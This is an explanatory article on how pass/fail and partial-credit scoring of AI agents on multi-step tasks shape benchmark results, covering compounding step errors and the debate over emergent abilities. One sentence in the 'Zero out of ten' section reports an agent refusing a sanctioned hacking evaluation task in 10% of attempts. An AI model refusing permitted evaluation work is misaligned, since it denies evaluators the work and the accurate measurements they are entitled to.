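# Pass/Fail and Partial-Credit Scoring of AI Agents on Multi-Step Tasks

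## How pass/fail scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, takes an action like typing a command or clicking a button, reads the result, and continues until it stops or runs out of time. Agents take on tasks that need many such actions, such as fixing a bug in a program, or copying figures from a stack of invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing the total. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmark scores to compare agents and judge how fast they are improving.

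Agents are usually graded pass or fail. A run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task, scores 1 if the whole task meets its success criterion and 0 otherwise. On long tasks, if an agent gets slightly better at every part of the work each year, its average score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The agent really does finish a task it previously could not, but its skills may have improved steadily throughout.

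### What a grader records

Researchers disagree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which emphasizes that a model directs its own process and tool use. For scoring, it matters that nobody tests a model alone. Anthropic's practical guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the term agent harness for the software that carries the model's tool calls to a computer and returns the results. The score depends on both the model and the harness, so a better harness can raise it with no change in the model.

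The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. If an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, the grader should check the database for a reservation. Code, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person can do this checking. The benchmark's designer still has to decide how to combine the separate checks into one number.

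Requiring every check to pass is a very common choice. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that it most often reports its agent tests as average pass rates. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) drew tasks from 18 benchmarks to study whether agents can keep to a time limit, and tabulated how each benchmark grades a run. Eleven have a pass/fail rule. Six of those record only 0 or 1, while the other five have a partial scale and pass a run only if it gets the top score, by meeting every checkpoint or passing every hidden test. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, each run gets a partial score q between 0 and 1, and its pass/fail score is 1 if q = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a run with a partial score of 0.97 gets the same pass/fail score as a run with 0.

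Pass/fail scoring hides differences between agents that fail. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of two agents, one of which finishes eight of ten subtasks and the other one of ten; both score zero. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models compiled programs with their documentation and had them write new code that behaves the same way. In May 2026 none of the models had fully rebuilt a single program, so all nine tied at zero. The share of hidden tests passed is more informative. In October 2026 results for newer models on 14 of these tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recorded averages of 64% for Claude Fable 5.1, about 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% for GPT-6 Astra.

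Some benchmarks compute a partial-credit score that few people see. The graders for *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, give credit for partial progress, but the public leaderboard ranks models by pass rate.

### Kinds of partial credit

Partial credit means any score between 0 and 1 for a run that did not complete the task. The term covers several measurements that change in different ways as an agent improves.

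One partial-credit score is the fraction of checkpoints an agent meets. Checkpoints are intermediate conditions that count regardless of the order in which they are met. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, has about 27 checkpoints per task and compares the final state of the machine with all of them. An agent that fails only the third checkpoint still gets credit for the rest.

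Milestones are stricter, because the agent must pass them in a fixed order. In the hacking exercises of *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), each problem has a single route to the solution, and the checkpoints follow it: find a service, recover a password, get a first foothold on the machine, gain full control. The natural score is how far the agent got. An agent that gets stuck early receives no credit for skills it would have needed later.

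A weighted rubric gives some criteria more points than others. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a question about Meta's share of American social media advertising revenue in 2025. An agent earns 10 points for finding each of the two right documents, 30 for extracting Meta's four quarterly figures, 20 for extracting the industry total, and 10 each for the sum, the division and the final answer. An agent that makes its only mistake in the division also gets the final answer wrong, so it scores 80 out of 100. Under the strict rule that every criterion must be met, it fails.

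Finally, some tasks have a continuous result and no natural point of completion, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Among the 18 benchmarks in *AgentTime*, one measures how much money a simulated company has at the end, and another measures the accuracy of a small model that the agent has trained. These tasks can be scored pass/fail only if someone picks a threshold. If the threshold is a 10% speed-up, an agent that improves from 9% to 11% goes from failing to passing.

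The choice of score can change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues scored the same runs of 15 models in several ways. Claude Opus 5 led on the weighted rubric, 87.6% to 85.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on strict passes, 71.5% to 69.1%. The strict lead is only three questions out of 123, with one run per question, so that ranking is not very reliable. But all 15 models scored lower on strict passes than on the weighted rubric, by 14 to 32 percentage points.

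Partial scores have problems too, because someone has to choose the weights and a judge has to apply them. On the multi-turn tasks in *Bank-World*, Claude Opus had the highest average partial score under one judge model, but Gemini led by 0.005 when the researchers switched to another. Opus had the highest pass rate under both judges, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

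### Twenty steps

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent passes only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply and it passes with probability pⁿ. Reliability engineers have long used the same calculation for machines whose parts must all work.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the result as a proposition about the error rate ε = 1 − p. The probability of completing all n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The bound is useful because εn is the expected number of errors in a run. With a 5% error rate over 20 steps, the expected number of errors is one and the bound is e^(−1), or about 37%, close to the exact 36%.

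The exponent n also amplifies relative gains in p. Since the logarithm of completion is n times the logarithm of p, a 1% relative gain in p produces roughly an n% relative gain in completion. On a 20-step task, raising p from 0.90 to 0.909 raises completion from 12.2% to 14.8%, a relative gain of 22%. The gain is 22% rather than 20% because the per-step gains compound.

Now let the agent improve further, and score the same 20 steps in three ways.

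| Step accuracy (p) | Runs that complete all 20 steps | Average progress along a chain that stops at the first failure | Average score on an unordered checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% | 99% |

The completion column rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising the per-step success rate from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a third of a percentage point to completion, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15 points. The same formula produces every row, but someone who saw only this column might suppose that the agent had acquired a new ability around the middle of the table.

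The checklist column is just p, because each item earns its share regardless of the others. In one respect it misleads more than the completion column does, because it makes a large improvement look small. When the checklist score rises from 80% to 99%, the agent goes from almost never finishing the job to finishing it four times in five.

Progress along a chain falls between the two. The agent gets credit for step k only if the first k steps all succeed, which has probability pᵏ, so the average share completed is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n. This partial-credit score still doubles between p = 0.80 and p = 0.90. In a chain too long for any agent to finish, the average number of steps before the first failure is p/(1 − p), which is 4, 9, 19, 49 and 99 for the five rows of the table. A chart of milestones reached can therefore bend sharply upwards too, so readers need to know what curve steady improvement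 would produce under partial credit.

When a task has many requirements that must all be met, agents also pass the whole task less often than they meet each requirement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites an early example from 2024, in which GPT-4 produced travel plans that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, although it met single constraints far more often. Probabilities also multiply across runs. If an agent passes 75% of the time, the chance that it passes all of three separate runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. Researchers write the chance of passing all k runs as pass^k.

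Small gains from training on individual actions can add up to a large gain in completed tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The base model assigned about the same likelihood to the trained version's individual actions as to its own, but the trained version's whole successful runs were far less probable under the base model than under the trained one. The paper suggests that this may be why the trained agent completes tasks that the base model fails over many attempts, even if it did not improve at every action.

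### Zero out of ten

The formula gives a smooth curve, even when the curve is steep. Benchmark scores estimate points on that curve from only a few runs, which adds a second source of jumps.

An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task will fail every one of ten runs 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Few testers run a single task that many times. *sudo L7* reports three attempts per task, and *Bank-World* reports eight. At 95% confidence, zero successes in ten runs is compatible with any true success rate up to 26%. On the 20-step task, a 26% success rate corresponds to a step accuracy of 0.93, so an agent's step accuracy can rise to 0.93 while its recorded score stays at zero.

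Three successive agents with step accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 would have true pass rates of 1%, 12% and 36%. With ten runs each, the first two would both pass none about one time in four. The third would then probably pass three or four, and the published chart would show 0%, 0% and about 35%.

Averaging over many tasks removes most of this floor effect. With 60 tasks and three attempts at each, *sudo L7* has 180 runs per model, and an agent with a 5% chance on every task would score zero overall about once in ten thousand times. The floor still matters for results on a single hard task or the few hardest, and announcements that a model has done something for the first time tend to be based on such results. Step-level data help a lot here, because ten failed runs of 20 steps can still provide up to 200 observations for estimating p. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*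 (2025) goes further and estimates the success rate on a random sample of steps before anyone pays for a full run.

An agent can also score zero for reasons other than ability. The AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from a set of hacking tasks and found one agent that refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores 0% over many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. The model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected 96.124991…. The same model scored 95% after researchers fixed the grading and made the harness less restrictive.

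### What the formula assumes

The formula pⁿ assumes that the steps are independent, that the task needs every one of them, and that the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions holds fully in real tasks, and the departures mostly raise the completion rate above what the formula predicts.

Errors are not independent when they cluster in the same runs. An agent that misreads its instructions early in a run may get most of the later steps wrong, while its other runs have no errors. In the extreme case, an agent with a step accuracy of 0.80 gets every step in a run either right or wrong, and it completes 80% of its runs instead of the 1% expected if errors were independent. The *FinFIRST* results show some clustering. Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of all criteria, and questions had 5.7 criteria on average. Independent misses would give a strict pass rate of about 47%, but the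 actual rate was 69%. On chains of 20 dependent requests to software services, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports 73% completion, compared with 35% expected if errors were independent, though part of that gap comes from a grader that skips some intermediate checks.

The formula can be adapted to steps that are not independent. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones went right, their product is exactly the probability of completing the task, for any agent. However, these probabilities may change as a run goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same constant-p formula but reports that step accuracy does not stay constant over long runs.

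Whether an agent must complete every step depends on the task and the grader. Often several routes lead to the same outcome, so an agent can skip or replace a step. Steps also have no natural size, so one analyst may count one step where another counts five. Dividing a task into finer steps raises both the per-step success rate p and the number of steps n, which leaves the predicted completion rate unchanged. A claim that agents improved only slightly per step therefore has no clear meaning without a definition of a step.

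Recovery may matter most of the three. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective step accuracy rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.90, an agent that learns to repair half its errors has an effective accuracy of 0.95, and its completion rate on the 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better than before. A jump in completion can therefore reflect a real and fairly specific improvement in catching and fixing errors, which a count of first-try errors would miss. Agents may still be poor at recovery. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has committed to a wrong intermediate state deep into a long run has little ability to detect the error and go back.

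### Jumps and axes

A score jumps when it rises much more over one stretch of the horizontal axis than it did over earlier stretches of the same length. The axis might be release date, model size, training compute, or something else, and a score that jumps when plotted against one of these can rise gradually when plotted against another.

The shape of the completion curve for the 20-step task depends on the horizontal axis. Plotted against the per-step success rate p, completion steepens all the way to the top. Plotted against time, with a per-step error rate that starts at 20% and halves every year, completion goes 1%, 12%, 36%, 60%, 78%, 88%, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Adding steps also affects the two plots differently. To go from 10% to 90% completion, p must rise from 0.891 to 0.995 with 20 steps, and from 0.977 to 0.999 with 100 steps, a range about a fifth as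 wide. But in both cases the error rate must halve a little under four and a half times. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, a longer task therefore delays the climb without making it steeper.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 models against training computation. Scores stay near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rise sharply between a 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model trained with more computation. If the chart were ordered by model size, these two would swap places, and the smaller model would have the higher score. The paper suggests that the jump comes from errors accumulating across steps, since the last step in one set of problems is simple division, which larger models are unlikely to acquire suddenly.

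The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as capabilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly past some threshold. Discussions of these abilities usually measure the threshold in model size or computation. The counterargument that such thresholds come from the choice of metric began with arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. But finer metrics do not smooth every curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice examinations, scores began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This happened whether the researchers counted right answers or used a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer.

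## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the first dispute over sudden abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The small versions could hardly add three-digit numbers, and the larger ones could. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected this and dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called such abilities emergent and stressed that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

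The arithmetic test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, with the 13-billion-parameter version. The score of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose sharply at about 10²³ operations. Only the largest GPT-3 had any real success on sums with four or five digits.

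A flat stretch like this can mislead developers. With one example in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general type, beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had suggested.

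Many of the cases came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, can make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss fell even among models that still scored at chance. Srivastava and colleagues also found that accuracy rose abruptly while loss improved more smoothly, and they asked whether the metric was partly responsible.

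Wei and colleagues nevertheless thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there are no steps to compound. When they rescored three text-producing tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, the jumps appeared in the same places.

### Three tests of the metric

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, turned the worry about metrics into predictions. It assumes a model family whose loss falls smoothly with size. If the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α is negative. (A token is the unit of text a model produces at a time, here one or more digits.) The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer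 right is then roughly the L-th power of that probability, the same multiplication as in the 20-step task.

Their alternative to exact match is token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of wrong tokens. On a five-token answer, if the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, exact match rises from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

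When accuracy is plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, longer answers delay the rise in accuracy without making it steeper, as longer tasks did when the error rate halved every year. An answer of L tokens needs a model L^(1/|α|) times as large to reach the accuracy of a one-token answer, so with α = −0.5 a five-token answer needs a model 25 times as large.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated more test problems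 to detect low success rates, and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected from the formula.

This is good evidence that the small models had some arithmetic ability that the original test sets were too small to detect. It's weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because the curve has only four points and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. The jump that Wei and colleagues placed at 13 billion parameters falls inside that gap.

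The survey of BIG-bench covered far more tasks, but it relied on published results. Schaeffer and colleagues flagged possible jumps with a score from the BIG-bench paper, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model to the next larger one. For example, results of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would score 3, and results of 1, 2, 3 and 40 would score 39. By this measure, at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed emergence. Wei's hand-labelled list had four metrics showing emergence, and two of them accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. These two were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

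The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how many BIG-bench results use those two metrics overall. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The jumps LaMDA showed on some tasks under multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

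In the last test, the researchers tried to create apparent jumps by changing the metric. They used image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several answers in a row right to score a point. These results show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the model, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

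Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in general. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which gives close to 90,000 combinations, and some would probably show a jump by chance.

### Nearly right is still wrong

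Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, wrote one of the replies, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any credit for it would be arbitrary and would give little information about whether the model can add. On this view, exact match measures what people care about, and a jump in exact-match scores is no less important when a smoother metric shows gradual improvement.

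I think Wei's point is right about sums, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' main claim. They asked whether the model changed suddenly, while Wei's example is about whether its usefulness did. A model can improve gradually and still become useful suddenly. How far the example applies to longer tasks depends on whether someone can use unfinished work, and a sum with one wrong digit is an extreme case because it has almost no use.

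Wei's other point, about prediction, is harder to answer. A smooth substitute metric would matter a great deal if it let researchers forecast exact match in a larger model, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The loss on the six BIG-bench tasks had improved early without showing when the scores would rise sharply. On one of them, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet, the loss also had a large kink.

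*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to how they are computed. A benchmark converts the model's log-likelihoods into accuracy through a series of transformations that make the result harder to predict. The last one picks the most probable option, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

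Boaz Barak made a different case in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply around the time the typical jump reaches a metre. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves in language models arise this way, but argues that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are a series of hurdles, and failing at one can ruin everything after it. The sudden rise in completed tasks then reflects the task itself, which requires every step to go right.

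Barak argues that forecasters often can't measure each hurdle separately, because we don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Even with an exact forecast of a model's loss, we may be unable to say which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

### Thresholds in the loss and successes too rare to see

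Schaeffer and colleagues assume that something underlying the score improves smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this by training more than 30 models on the same data and scoring them on 12 sets of questions as training progressed. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the pre-training loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exams and two of math word problems), models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

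The examination thresholds still appear under a continuous measure, and the paper explains well why another continuous measure, the Brier score, can hide them. Lower Brier scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one arbitrary option averages 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer. A falling Brier score may therefore mean only that the model has become less overconfident. Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar on three multiple-choice tasks, where larger models gave less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong answers. This weakens the LaMDA test, since some of the smooth improvement there may have had little to do with getting questions right.

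The researchers checked continuous measures only on the examinations, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold on the word problems, which are the multi-step tasks in the set. Scores also rose gradually from 2.2 rather than jumping.

Researchers can also measure success rates below the threshold by keeping exact match and sampling many more answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had each model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. If the first pass comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K. Small models that score zero on ordinary tests succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

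Hu and colleagues then did part of what Wei had asked for. They used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve programming problems at a rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of their four predictions. The same forecast for a second model series was about 3% too high, and the forecast for Emoji Movie, a task of guessing film titles from emoji, was 19% too high. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit.

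Hu and colleagues fitted success rates with exp(−cN^(−α)), the same curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from a smoothly falling loss. On at least five of eight tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately unnatural patterns, success grew faster than the curve allows, which they call accelerated emergence. Wei and colleagues had listed this group of tasks as smoothly improving and Emoji Movie as emergent, so the finer measure nearly reversed the two labels. The two teams studied models of very different sizes, and each of the unnatural tasks had only 20 questions, but the result suggests that an ordinary score chart is a poor guide to which abilities are hard to predict.

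Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step tasks can't explain the acceleration. Suppose each step follows the standard curve, with its own constants cᵢ and αᵢ. The negative logarithm of the chance of completing all steps is then the sum of the terms cᵢN^(−αᵢ). Progress in small models comes mostly from the fast-improving steps, and in larger models the slowest-improving step limits it, so growth can slow relative to the standard curve but not accelerate. If every step has the same α, the whole task follows the standard curve exactly, with a larger c. A multi-step task can still look sudden on an ordinary chart, because the standard curve already looks sudden there.

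Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data more closely, as expected, since it has more adjustable constants. They themselves call this validation superficial.

### One training run per size

Most charts in this dispute show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded on the longer sums and a group that failed. For the most part, the share of successful runs rose gradually with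 model size.

That is enough to produce a jump. If three runs in ten succeed at one size and seven in ten at the next, a laboratory that trains one model of each size will see a failure followed by a success about half the time. With other seeds it might see a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds that produced jumps and others that produced smooth curves.

The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring didn't cause the split. They got a similar result with a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, by resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When a tenth of the mix was MMLU questions, some runs scored close to zero and others scored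 at or above the 25% expected from guessing. But the runs near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the result shows a sudden gain in following a format and gives little evidence of sudden gains in knowledge. Resetting the last layers is also only a stand-in for training a large model from scratch many times, which would take much more compute.

Later work also found sudden changes within single training runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed the public Pythia models as they learned to copy repeated random sequences, and measured the gain in log-probability, a continuous measure with no pass mark. The gain rose from 0.022 at one saved stage of training to 9.7 at the next. The jump therefore appeared even without pass/fail scoring, but there was an earlier sign of it. Copying relies on attention to the previous token, and this internal pattern had already grown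 to about ten times its baseline by the earlier stage. The saved stages are some way apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it appears.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the variation between seeds on Pythia models. It also supports an older hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills abruptly, and that the overall loss looks smooth because it averages over them. If so, a smooth average is not evidence that any particular skill improved smoothly.

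By 2026 the literature had mostly settled on the view that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden abilities but not all. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches this conclusion because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity in forecasting. The remaining irregularity is considerable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 showed five kinds of irregular behaviour, including sudden breakthroughs, scores that fell as models grew and scores with no trend.

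### From single answers to agents

All of this evidence comes from models that answer a question or continue a text, and the argument from metrics relies on that setting. A sum has one right answer of known length, so researchers can count wrong digits or look up the probability the model gave to each token. An agent may fix a bug in many different ways, and no reference text exists to compare its work with. Hu and colleagues had this problem even with short programs, where several correct solutions exist and the probability of one of them doesn't give the probability of success. They dealt with it by sampling up to 100,000 attempts at a question, which would be impractical for a task that takes an agent an hour.

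Tools change what counts as a step. A model that writes out a four-digit sum directly has to get each token right, but an agent can pass the sum to a calculator, so the number of digits hardly matters. The agent can still copy a number wrongly or choose the wrong operation, and we would learn little about either mistake by counting correct digits. Even without a calculator, the format of the answer matters a lot. Wei and colleagues report that space for intermediate working improved eight-digit addition in LaMDA models with as few as 40 million parameters. Those models had extra training for this, so the comparison with GPT-3 is loose, but the size at which an ability appears clearly depends on what the model is allowed to do before it answers.

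The largest difference between GPT-3's arithmetic and agent tasks is feedback. Under exact match, one wrong digit made GPT-3's answer fail, and the model got no feedback about the error. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message can try again, so a mistake may only delay it. The agent can also make things worse by deleting a file it needs or basing the next hour of work on a false reading.

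## Long chains of simple steps: does accuracy per step predict completion?

Researchers test whether the completion rate follows pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps, by building artificial chains in which a model repeats one easy operation and a program checks the results. These chains let them compare step accuracy with completion under controlled conditions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the formula to ask how long a chain a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H, the chance of getting H steps right in a row, equal to s and taking logarithms gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

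H = ln(s)/ln(p).

An agent with a step accuracy of 0.90 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 0.99, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 0.999 to about 693. When the step accuracy p is close to 1, the length H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles the length.

To go from 100 steps to 200, a model must raise its step accuracy from 99.31% to 99.65%, and to reach 400 steps, it needs only 99.83%. Each doubling needs about half the accuracy gain of the one before. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to stall even if the length of chain the model can complete kept growing exponentially. This apparent stall is the illusion in the paper's title.

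The formula also predicts how the completion rate falls as chains get longer. Doubling a chain's length should square the completion rate, so 80% becomes 64%. The length a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time, whatever its accuracy per step.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

The paper's main experiment tests only execution. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge, because the list is in the prompt, and no plan, because the researchers choose the words. A step counts as right if the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the measure separates new errors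 from inherited ones.

The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs were still free of mistakes, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that share would have stayed above half for 68 turns. Since it fell below half by turn 15, the model's step accuracy must have averaged no more than about 95.5%. Accuracy fell along the chain, so anyone predicting completion from the first step alone would have badly overestimated it.

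Testing the parts of a step separately would also have been misleading, because the hard part was keeping track of a running total while doing something else. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up.

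Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, so length accounts for part of the drop. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Scale fixed only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors.

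Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. One possible reason is that the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Another is that reinforcement learning trains them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the preceding text.

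If a single error fails the run, self-conditioning lowers the average step accuracy but not the completion rate, because the extra errors come after the run has already failed. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time until its first error, and 80% of the time afterwards. It completes 67% of its runs. Its accuracy averaged over all steps is about 95%, and putting that average into pⁿ would predict a completion rate of only 36%.

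Self-conditioning does affect completion when an agent can still repair its work, because it makes repair less likely. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since whether a step was right on such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one go. The researchers gave models a list of words in a single message and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of more than six words. With thinking, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 words and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the formula, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99%, so a gain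 of 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy goes with a fivefold increase in length. This conversion is only illustrative, because a model can split a list and add the parts in any order, and the researchers checked only the final total.

### Chained school problems

In the running-sum experiment, larger models and thinking models both did better at long chains, but the experiment didn't train any model to do so. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do better at long chains in *h1*. They linked school arithmetic problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. They then compared two ways of training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, using the same amount of computation for each.

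| Problems in the chain | Before training | pⁿ, from the single-problem score | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 56.7% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

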